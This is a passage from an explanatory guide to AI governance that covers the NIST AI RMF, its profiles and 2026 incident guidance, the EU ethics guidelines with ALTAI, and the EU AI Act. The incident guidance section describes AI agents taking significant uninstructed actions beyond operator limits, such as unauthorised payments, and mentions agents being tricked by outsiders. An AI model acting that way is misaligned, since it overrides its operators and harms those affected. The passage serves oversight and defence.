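A profile is a version of the framework adapted to a particular sector, technology or organisation. NIST describes several kinds but prescribes no template, and an organisation can write its own. A company will probably find it most practical to write two, one describing its current practice and one describing its target. If a bank's current profile shows that its inventory omits models bought from vendors, and its target profile includes them, the bank can assign someone to add them.

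NIST itself has published one major profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), which defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information | Easier access to knowledge or designs for such weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence |
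| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Easier production of threats, incitement or advice on self-harm |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Effects of the heavy use of computing power |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance between groups and overly uniform outputs |
| Human-AI configuration | People trusting a system too much, distrusting it unduly or growing emotionally attached to it |
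| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including disinformation campaigns |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and new ways to attack the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Parts from suppliers that a user cannot trace or check |

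The profile offers more than 200 actions to address these risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They mostly concern governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents. A company that uses a chatbot to answer customers can skip much of this. It would probably start with confabulation, data privacy and excessive trust in the chatbot, and leave weapons-related risks to the model's developer.

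Parts of the profile are out of date. NIST reported research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond what a search engine offers, but that research tested models from 2024 or earlier, which were far weaker than today's. NIST also limited the profile to risks with existing evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. It wrote the profile under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the profile was still on NIST's website in mid-2026.

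The next profile will cover critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply. NIST released a concept note, an early outline of the profile, on 7 April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The finished profile should point operators to specific practices for managing AI risks in their facilities.

The similarly named *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts a different NIST framework, the Cybersecurity Framework, which helps organisations protect their computer systems. NIST published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, with comments due by 30 January 2026. Its three focus areas are securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks carried out with AI. The third could matter even to a company that uses no AI, since criminals may still use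 AI against it. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the profile adds AI priorities to the Cybersecurity Framework and does not replace any existing framework. Security teams can therefore address AI within a framework they already know, but the profile won't help them judge whether, for example, a hiring tool is fair.

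### The revision ordered in 2025

In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework.

The instruction affects some parts of the framework much more than others. The clearest target is the third category of Govern, under which organisations should prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". Map also contains a subcategory on demographic diversity among the people who assess a system. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in any of the 72 subcategories, but Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact and the Generative AI Profile covers misinformation under information integrity. Measure 2.11 concerns bias in the system rather than diversity among staff, so NIST could comply with the instruction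 without changing it, though it may still choose to change it.

NIST had not released an "AI RMF 2.0" by the summer of 2026, although several websites refer to one as published. In August, the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* still carried a notice that a revised version was in progress. The Playbook will follow once the framework is finished. The audit firm I.S. Partners notes that NIST has issued no document labelled 2.0. But a blog article of March 2026, *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), implies that NIST has just issued a revised framework, then describes the revision as under way.

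Readers can check such reports against NIST's version numbers. A major revision changes the first number and a minor revision changes the second. NIST also promised to list every change, with its date and a description, in a table in the document. It planned to review the framework, with formal input from the AI community, by 2028. Until a new version appears, a company should cite "AI RMF 1.0" in its policies and keep a copy, because the text on NIST's website may change.

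### "Super intelligence" and the documents of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in their official communications and other non-statutory documents. The new term covers the same technologies for now, because the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. Existing regulations and contracts can stay as they are. The order also called for proposals to Congress on a definition of the new term, so the two terms could still come to mean different things.

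The wording is easy to misunderstand because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. A NIST document on "SI systems" may concern ordinary software. NIST renamed its topic page *Super intelligence*, but on 30 September the page still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. It is worth searching for NIST guidance under both terms.

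NIST's main publications of that autumn are separate from the framework and address more capable systems. In October its centre for super intelligence standards, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), but it may also help those that deploy them.

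The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. An unauthorised payment by an agent could be an example. If an outsider had tricked the agent into paying, the event would not count, because the outsider instructed the action. The agencies recommend ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. For example, developers should give agents only the access they need, be able to stop them quickly, verify that containment works before restarting an agent, and notify the government of incidents.

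Two more publications followed in early November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting with more than 400 participants and listed an update of NIST's general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents as future work. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with a focus on agents. The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026. A shared vocabulary helps buyers ask vendors which attacks they have tested for.

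### Criticism and the case for flexibility

The framework's most obvious weakness is that it sets no thresholds. In the hiring example, NIST told the employer to define an acceptable difference, but the 80% figure came from employment guidelines and the five points from the employer's managers. A competitor could allow a gap of 20 points, document it and satisfy the same subcategory.

The NIST framework does not require anyone outside an organisation to check its work. Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments should involve independent assessors, internal experts who did not build the system, or both. The organisation may also choose which subcategories to apply. For both reasons, a customer learns very little from a vendor's claim to follow the framework. The customer can learn more by asking which subcategories the vendor applies and requesting the record for one of them.

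NIST defends its flexible process by arguing that it suits more organisations. This argument has considerable merit. A limit designed for hiring would make no sense for a system that finds cracks in machine parts, and a small firm would struggle to apply all 72 subcategories. Fixed numbers might also conflict with the limits that regulators already set in some industries. NIST took the same approach in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August 2026 draft on testing. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on uniform tests.

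The need for flexibility is a better reason for leaving out numerical thresholds than for leaving out independent review. NIST could advise independent review of systems that affect jobs or loans without setting any thresholds or burdening small firms with low-risk systems. Flexibility also makes the framework harder to use for organisations without expert staff. The privacy group EPIC wrote a series of articles, including *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, to distil the framework's instructions, which suggests that many readers need help turning them into a plan. In 2023, NIST also had no evidence that the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy. It left such evaluations for later and encouraged users to judge for themselves whether the framework had helped them.

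The framework also gives little guidance on the most capable models. None of its subcategories deals specifically with AI agents, and the Generative AI Profile excludes the speculative risks of more advanced systems. NIST covers some of this ground in the incident practices and in a draft of 24 November 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on how to test how much AI increases what people can do. A company that develops or deploys powerful agents therefore needs several NIST documents and has to work out for itself how to use them together.

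Finally, the order to remove certain subjects shows that a government can change the framework for political reasons. NIST developed version 1.0 through public drafts and workshops, but the White House chose the subjects to delete, and a later administration could restore them. Such changes are awkward for a company that wants stable rules, especially if it operates in several countries. The practical damage is limited, though, because a company can keep any subcategory it finds useful, and deleting words from a voluntary framework does not repeal a statute. An employer in the United States must still comply with anti-discrimination laws, so it has good reason to keep testing its hiring tool regardless of any changes to Measure 2.11.

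## The EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and their assessment list

The EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI start from fundamental rights, such as human dignity and non-discrimination, whereas NIST's framework starts from risk. From these rights, the guidelines derive questions that a company can answer about a single system. The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), published separately in 2020, is the revised version of these questions.

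### An expert group without legal power

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members from industry, universities and civil society. The group released a draft that December, received more than 500 comments on it and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

The guidelines are not binding because they express only the views of an advisory group, which cannot pass EU laws. The group also wrote that the guidelines should not replace or discourage regulation.

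### From fundamental rights to seven requirements

Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness has a technical side, such as resistance to attack, and a social side, because even a well-built system can do harm in the wrong setting. The guidelines give advice only on ethics and robustness and assume that companies obey the law, so a bank could follow them fully and still breach a consumer credit law.

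The group derived four ethical principles from fundamental rights:

- Respect for human autonomy: people who deal with an AI system keep control over their own decisions.
- Prevention of harm: the system does not cause or worsen harm to people, including harm to their mental health.
- Fairness: benefits and costs fall justly, and people can contest a decision.
- Explicability: people can learn what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it produced a particular result.

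Since nobody could test a credit model against "fairness" in this form, the guidelines turn the principles into seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: the system should help people make informed decisions, and people should be able to supervise it and step in.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system should be accurate, reliable and secure. It needs a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
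3. Privacy and data governance: the system should protect personal data. Its operators should control the quality of the data and who has access to it.
4. Transparency: the organisation should be able to trace how the system reached a result and explain it in a way that suits the listener. People should know that they are dealing with AI and what its limits are.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system should avoid unfair bias and be usable by people with disabilities. Those it affects should have a say in its development.
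6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers should consider the system's energy use and its effects on work, democracy and future generations.
7. Accountability: somebody should answer for the system and its results, auditors should be able to examine it, and people it harms should have a way to obtain redress.

### Conflicts between principles, and methods

The four principles can conflict, and the guidelines do not rank them. Their example is predictive policing, which may help prevent crime but can involve surveillance that restricts liberty and privacy. Decision-makers should reason from evidence, document the trade-off and keep reviewing it. Similar conflicts arise in more ordinary work. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) points out that detailed audit logs make an organisation more accountable but create privacy risks.

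Under the guidelines, some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and not open to trade-offs. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, the system should not go ahead in that form, but the company that wants to build it makes this judgement itself.

The guidelines also suggest methods for meeting the requirements. The technical ones include testing, techniques for explaining outputs, and rules built into the system about what it must always or never do. For example, a lender could block its model from using the default rate at an applicant's college, the input that caused trouble for Earnest Operations. The non-technical methods include regulation, codes of conduct, standards, certification, staff training and diverse development teams.

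### How ALTAI came about and how it works

The 2019 guidelines ended with a first version of the assessment list, which the Commission tested from 26 June to 1 December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, as Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) report in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*. They could answer a questionnaire or submit examples of good practice, and the expert group interviewed fifty companies in depth. The group published the resulting list, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, on 17 July 2020.

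The feedback concerned the list's feasibility, content, structure and relation to existing rules. According to the website of the online version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group shortened the list, removed overlaps, let users skip questions that did not apply and separated legal obligations from recommendations. It also used fewer adjectives that are open to interpretation, though several questions are still about whether a measure is "adequate" or "appropriate".

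*From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, which discusses AI tools for hospitals, counts 63 questions in ALTAI. Many come in pairs, the first about a risk, such as whether users might rely on the system too much, and the second about what the organisation has done to address it. Organisations can skip questions or add their own to suit their sector. Before they start, they should carry out a separate fundamental rights impact assessment, which examines whether the system might, for example, discriminate against people or harm children.

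The expert group recommends that a mixed team answer the questions, and suggests including designers and developers, data scientists, purchasing staff, the employees who will work with the system, lawyers or compliance officers, and managers. The vendor's developers would know how the model works, but only the bank's loan officers could say whether they have time to question its scores.

The online version produces a spider diagram, a chart with one axis for each requirement, and a list of recommendations. Radclyffe and colleagues found that it does not show how much each question counts towards the score or how it uses written answers. They also criticise the tool for leaving the fundamental rights assessment to companies, few of which have ever carried one out, and because a missing or alarming assessment does not affect the score. The expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed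 with ALTAI meets the seven requirements.

### Four questions on human oversight

ALTAI distinguishes three forms of oversight. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision. A human on the loop can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. A human in command oversees the system's wider effects and decides whether and when to use it.

Suppose the bank's credit-scoring model handles 6,000 loan applications a month. It approves 4,000 automatically and proposes to refuse the other 2,000, and five loan officers make the final decision on those. The table shows two ways to answer four of ALTAI's questions, in shortened form.

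| Question | Empty answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of human oversight does the system have? | Human-in-the-loop. | An officer decides on every proposed refusal. An analyst checks 200 automatic approvals a month. The head of lending decides each year whether to keep the model. |
| Have the overseers had specific training? | Yes, all staff took the AI course. | Each officer reviewed 40 past cases, including 10 that the model got wrong. Two officers missed more than half of the errors and repeated the training. |
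| Can the bank detect adverse effects on applicants and respond to them? | Applicants can contact customer service. | The analyst reports each month how many refusals the officers overturn. Below 1% or above 10%, the head of credit risk investigates within five working days. |
| Is there a procedure for stopping the system safely? | The vendor can switch it off. | The duty manager can switch it off. In a trial in March this took 20 minutes. The officers then decided 150 applications a day by hand. |

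The empty answers could all be true. A bank could accurately describe its oversight as "human-in-the-loop" even if one officer handled all the refusals, about 100 a day, with less than five minutes for each. The useful answer names the people and the decisions they make, so a reader can work out whether the oversight is realistic.

The second and third answers are best read together. If the officers overturn almost no refusals, the model may be very good, or the officers may be approving whatever it proposes. The training exercise helps to tell these apart because the bank already knows which cases the model got wrong.

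The fourth answer shows that the bank could not keep up without the model. It receives about 300 applications per working day, and the backlog would grow by 150 a day if it switched the model off. The bank therefore needs more staff on call or a simpler model in reserve.

Each useful answer also points to evidence that somebody could check, although the online tool accepts a simple "yes" without any. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* suggests similar evidence for medical AI: an on-screen way to overrule the system, a display of its uncertainty, a policy for escalating difficult cases, and training materials.

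### What teams found when they used ALTAI

Teams that tried ALTAI generally found it usable. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* reports that partners in SHAPES, a European project on technology for older people, considered the tool reliable and easy to use. The paper also cites a study in which researchers were unsure whether ALTAI's definitions covered their work.

Deciding what to do about a low score was harder. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes AgeX, which estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. It scored lowest on human agency and oversight, with 3.66, so the developers added a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy. This is a weak remedy because a disclaimer does not help anyone notice or correct a wrong estimate. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine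 learning in Industry 5.0*, a team with business and technical backgrounds used the online tool to assess an industrial voice assistant. Human oversight again had one of the two lowest scores, but the tool offered no recommendation for improving it.

A team can also satisfy a requirement by reading it narrowly. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) tested a system that analyses X-ray images and explains its predictions. The developers judged that the interface met the oversight requirement because it told users they were dealing with AI. The radiologists and other specialists who tried the system did not fully trust it, and the developers concluded that it was not ready for real use. ALTAI's questions cover whether users know that AI is involved, but they also cover training, stopping the system and excessive reliance on it, which an on-screen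 notice does not address.

ALTAI's attempt to cover every kind of system causes other difficulties. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) applied it to a driver-assistance system developed by a fictional company. Most of the questions fitted, but the researchers wanted separate versions for the concept, development and operation phases, more questions for particular industries and a more readable order. *E-LENS* (2025) adds that ALTAI does not adapt its guidance to an organisation's experience with AI ethics, so a company that is just starting gets the same list as one with an ethics board.

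The most recent evidence comes from Prégent and Grinbaum, who report on eleven training sessions held between April and October 2026 with 432 participants, including research ethics reviewers, engineers, policymakers and students. The sessions used fictional scenarios based on real projects. In one, a driverless taxi blocked an ambulance outside a hospital and, on another trip, drove off with a passenger's medication in the boot. Participants had to identify the ethical issues, assign them to ALTAI's requirements and, in most sessions, choose up to eight measures.

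Many participants found problems easily but struggled to connect them with a requirement. Groups moved the same issue from privacy to well-being, or from non-discrimination to oversight. They also had trouble describing conflicts between requirements. Some reviewers wanted to adopt dozens of measures at once, so the trainers set a limit of eight.

Answers also varied by profession. Participants with legal training turned first to privacy and discrimination, many engineers began with robustness and safety, and some technical experts spent most of their time on a single technical fault. The trainers observed this informally and did not measure what anyone learned, but their impressions support the expert group's advice to use a mixed team. If a company leaves ALTAI to its engineers, they may cover robustness thoroughly but treat the other topics superficially.

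### The dispute over red lines

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, publicly accused it of weakening the guidelines under pressure from industry. Klöver and Fanta report his account in *No red lines*. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to list things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops they proposed red lines on research into autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry representatives then pressed the group to drop the term "red lines", and the final text contains neither that term nor "non-negotiable".

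Metzinger called this "ethics washing", meaning that companies prolong a debate about ethics to delay or prevent laws. In March he had already told an audience at the European Parliament that industry dominated the guidelines and that their concrete recommendations lacked substance (Metzinger, 2019). According to Klöver and Fanta, 23 of the 52 members came from companies and three more from industry associations, while only four were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, agreed that industry had too much weight. She said that the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby group, had made sure the term disappeared from the guidelines. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not adopt, endorsed the criticism in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

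The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment, so the public account comes mainly from members who wanted stronger wording. They provide good evidence of what the group removed, but weaker evidence of why. Not every deletion was due to industry pressure. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of human control. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group unless it removed the section. Only a footnote on the subject remained.

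The best reply to Metzinger is that the substance partly survived. The guidelines still discuss all four of his subjects as "critical concerns" and tell organisations to stop when no trade-off is acceptable. In his op-ed *Ethics washing made in Europe*, part of which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished, Metzinger himself called the result a compromise he was not proud of but also the best text in the world on the subject. In a 2021 interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre, he still considered the basic European idea exactly right.

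Defenders can also argue that bans belong in legislation, because a red line in a voluntary text would have stopped only companies willing to respect it. The expert group recommended risk-based governance of AI in June 2019, as Agence Europe reported in *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), the preamble of the AI Act refers to the guidelines. The Act prohibited some practices outright, but that took until 2024, and Metzinger's complaint was partly about delay.

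The guidelines list "critical concerns" for project managers to discuss but set no red lines, so a company that wants to rule out a use before anyone spends money on it has to write the ban itself. A bank that never wants to score customers by their political views, for example, needs its own rule against doing so.

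## What the EU AI Act requires and how it relates to the guidelines

The AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), turned part of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI into law. Other regulators had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, but the EU chose binding rules. In July 2026 the Parliament and Council amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which postponed the main duties and softened several of them. The law firm Osborne Clarke marks these changes in the full text of the Act in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

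### How the Act refers to the guidelines

*Recital 27*, a paragraph in the Act's preamble reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, names all seven requirements from the expert group's guidelines but calls them "seven non-binding ethical principles". A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties of its own. This one encourages companies and standards bodies to draw on the principles and recommends them as a basis for codes of conduct.

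Article 95 covers voluntary codes of conduct. A code can apply the Act's high-risk requirements to a system that is not high-risk. It can also cover matters the Act barely addresses, such as environmental impact, inclusive design and the EU ethics guidelines. It should have clear objectives and indicators that measure whether they are met. A single company may write its own code. For example, a bank with a simple customer chatbot could promise to test it every quarter and publish the error rate, though the Act sets no fine for breaking that promise.

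### Scope, role and risk class

The EU AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and anyone established in the EU who uses one professionally. It also covers companies elsewhere if people in the EU use the system's output. An American vendor that scores loan applicants for a French bank is therefore covered. The Act excludes military, defence and national security uses, as well as systems built solely for scientific research.

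A company's duties depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model is a deployer, and its vendor is the provider. A lender that builds a model for its own use is both.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider, perhaps without intending to, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider in the last way. The Omnibus specifies that the original provider must then supply documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer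 should therefore check the chatbot's terms for such a statement before using it to rank applicants.

The last thing to settle is the risk class. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* distinguishes four levels.

| Risk level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Prohibited |
| High | Credit scoring, recruitment tools, AI safety components in medical devices | Detailed duties for provider and deployer |
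| Limited (transparency) | Chatbots, deepfakes | Duty to inform people |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No specific duties |

The middle two levels can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, is high-risk and must also tell them they are talking to a machine.

A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under EU product safety law and needs an outside assessment. Or its purpose may be on the list in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

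- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit and life and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system on that list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on this exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The exception never applies to systems that profile people, so the bank's credit-scoring model is almost certainly high-risk.

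### Prohibited practices

Article 5 originally contained eight bans, which have applied since February 2025. They cover:

- manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social situation in a way that causes such harm
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
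- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to deduce characteristics such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- live biometric identification of people in public spaces for law enforcement, with exceptions such as the search for abduction victims

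The Omnibus added two bans, in force since 2 December 2026. One covers "nudification", the creation of realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these rules if it sells a system for creating such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The second condition matters most to companies that offer general image generators. A deployer breaks the rules only if it uses a system for the purpose of creating such material.

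The Act comes closer than the guidelines to the red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann proposed. It bans social scoring, but it bans identifying people by their faces only in some circumstances. Concealing that a system is AI usually breaches a transparency duty. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons because it excludes military uses.

### Duties for high-risk systems

Providers of high-risk systems carry most of the burden. The table applies their main duties to the credit-scoring model.

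| Article | Duty | What the vendor would do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the lifecycle | Identify who could suffer from wrong scores, reduce those risks and test the result |
| 10 | Govern data and examine it for bias | Check whether past loan records represent the people the model will score |
| 11 | Keep technical documentation | Describe the design, data and tests before the first sale |
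| 12 | Log events automatically | Make it possible to trace a score later |
| 13 | Give deployers instructions | State the intended purpose, the accuracy and the known limits |
| 14 | Design for human oversight | Let loan officers understand, overrule and stop the system |
| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Declare accuracy figures and protect the model against manipulation |
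| 17 | Run a quality management system | Assign responsibilities and set procedures for testing, changes and incidents |

The Act sets few numerical limits. It does not specify how accurate a credit score must be or how large a difference between groups is acceptable, so providers still have to choose those limits, as they do under the NIST framework. Under the Act, however, an authority can examine the choice and reject it.

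Before the sale, the vendor must also carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. For most purposes in Annex III, including credit scoring, the vendor does this itself. It then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the system. A CE mark on a credit model therefore doesn't mean an outsider has tested it. Many AI systems in products such as medical devices need an independent assessor, because product safety law already requires one.

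Under Article 26, the bank must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Loan officers who are too busy to question a score would be unlikely to meet that standard, even if the bank's policy gave them the role. The bank must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and tell applicants that it uses the system. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. People can also ask a deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

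Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a system. They must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong, then notify the authority of the results. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The bank must therefore carry out an assessment, but an ordinary private employer with a recruitment tool does not have to. This gap is curious, since a biased tool can do serious harm in hiring as well as in lending. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of their impact assessment under data protection law.

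### Transparency duties and general-purpose models

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. They must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that machines can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. Deployers must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

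The Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and general-purpose models according to their capability, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks and be built into many systems. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties do not apply to open-source models.

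Providers of models with "systemic risk" have additional duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and test it, including with simulated attacks. A bank that only uses a chatbot built on such a model has none of these duties. The rules for models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

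### Which of the seven requirements became law

The Act covers the technical requirements of the guidelines much better than the social ones.

| Requirement in the guidelines | Main binding provisions | How much became law |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Articles 14 and 26; ban on harmful manipulation in Article 5 | Most of it, for high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15; Article 55 for models with systemic risk | Most of it, for high-risk systems and the most capable models |
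| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 | Data quality; privacy remains mainly a matter for data protection law |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13, 50, 53 and 86 | Most of it, partly beyond high-risk systems |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Articles 5, 10 and 27; accessibility duty in Article 16 | Partial; no general duty to involve the people affected or build diverse teams |
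| Societal and environmental well-being | Energy documentation for general-purpose models | Very little |
| Accountability | Articles 12, 17, 26, 72, 73 and 99 | Records, monitoring and incident reports; little on redress |

The Act does least for the sixth requirement, societal and environmental well-being. Providers of general-purpose models must document their models' energy consumption, but the Act does not require them to reduce it. Nor does it require companies to assess a system's effects on democracy or on employment as a whole. Article 95 leaves environmental impact to voluntary codes. On accountability, people can complain to an authority and ask for an explanation, but the Act gives them no right to compensation, so they would have to seek it under other laws.

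Most of the Act's requirements in the table do not apply to systems outside the high-risk class. The guidelines and ALTAI are still useful for those systems, and they also help providers of high-risk systems with the fifth and sixth requirements. Completing the ALTAI questionnaire does not prove compliance with the Act, although some of the evidence behind the answers could be used for both.

### Fines

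The maximum fine depends on the breach and on the company's worldwide annual turnover.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Most other duties, including those of providers and deployers of high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion that breached Article 26 could be fined up to €60 million. For a software firm with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum fine for breaching its provider duties would be €600,000. The Omnibus extends the lower figure to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies, but not for prohibited practices.

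The list of breaches that can lead to the 3% fine does not include failing to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment or to meet the AI literacy duty. Penalties for these failures depend largely on national law, except for systems that the AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises directly. For those systems, any breach of the Act can lead to a fine. They include many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

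### The timetable and other changes in the Omnibus

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and in August 2027 for products. The Parliament and Council postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12, because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

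| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans and the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on nudification and child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
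| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the purposes in Annex III, such as credit and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

National authorities and the Commission began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). But the main duties for the bank's credit model won't apply for another year.

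Article 111 exempts systems that were on the market before the start date from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus clarifies that a system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model is. A vendor that sells its credit model to one EU bank in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the unchanged model to others for years without meeting those rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but there is no such deadline for private companies. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether authorities treat retraining a model as a significant change. In the meantime, a bank that wants the Act's protection can write the duties into its contract with the vendor.

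The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Some form of training is still compulsory, and Article 26 will still require the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent.

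Another change makes it easier to test for discrimination. To find out whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group, a bank may need data on ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, if other data would not be enough and the company protects the sensitive data, restricts access to it and deletes it afterwards.

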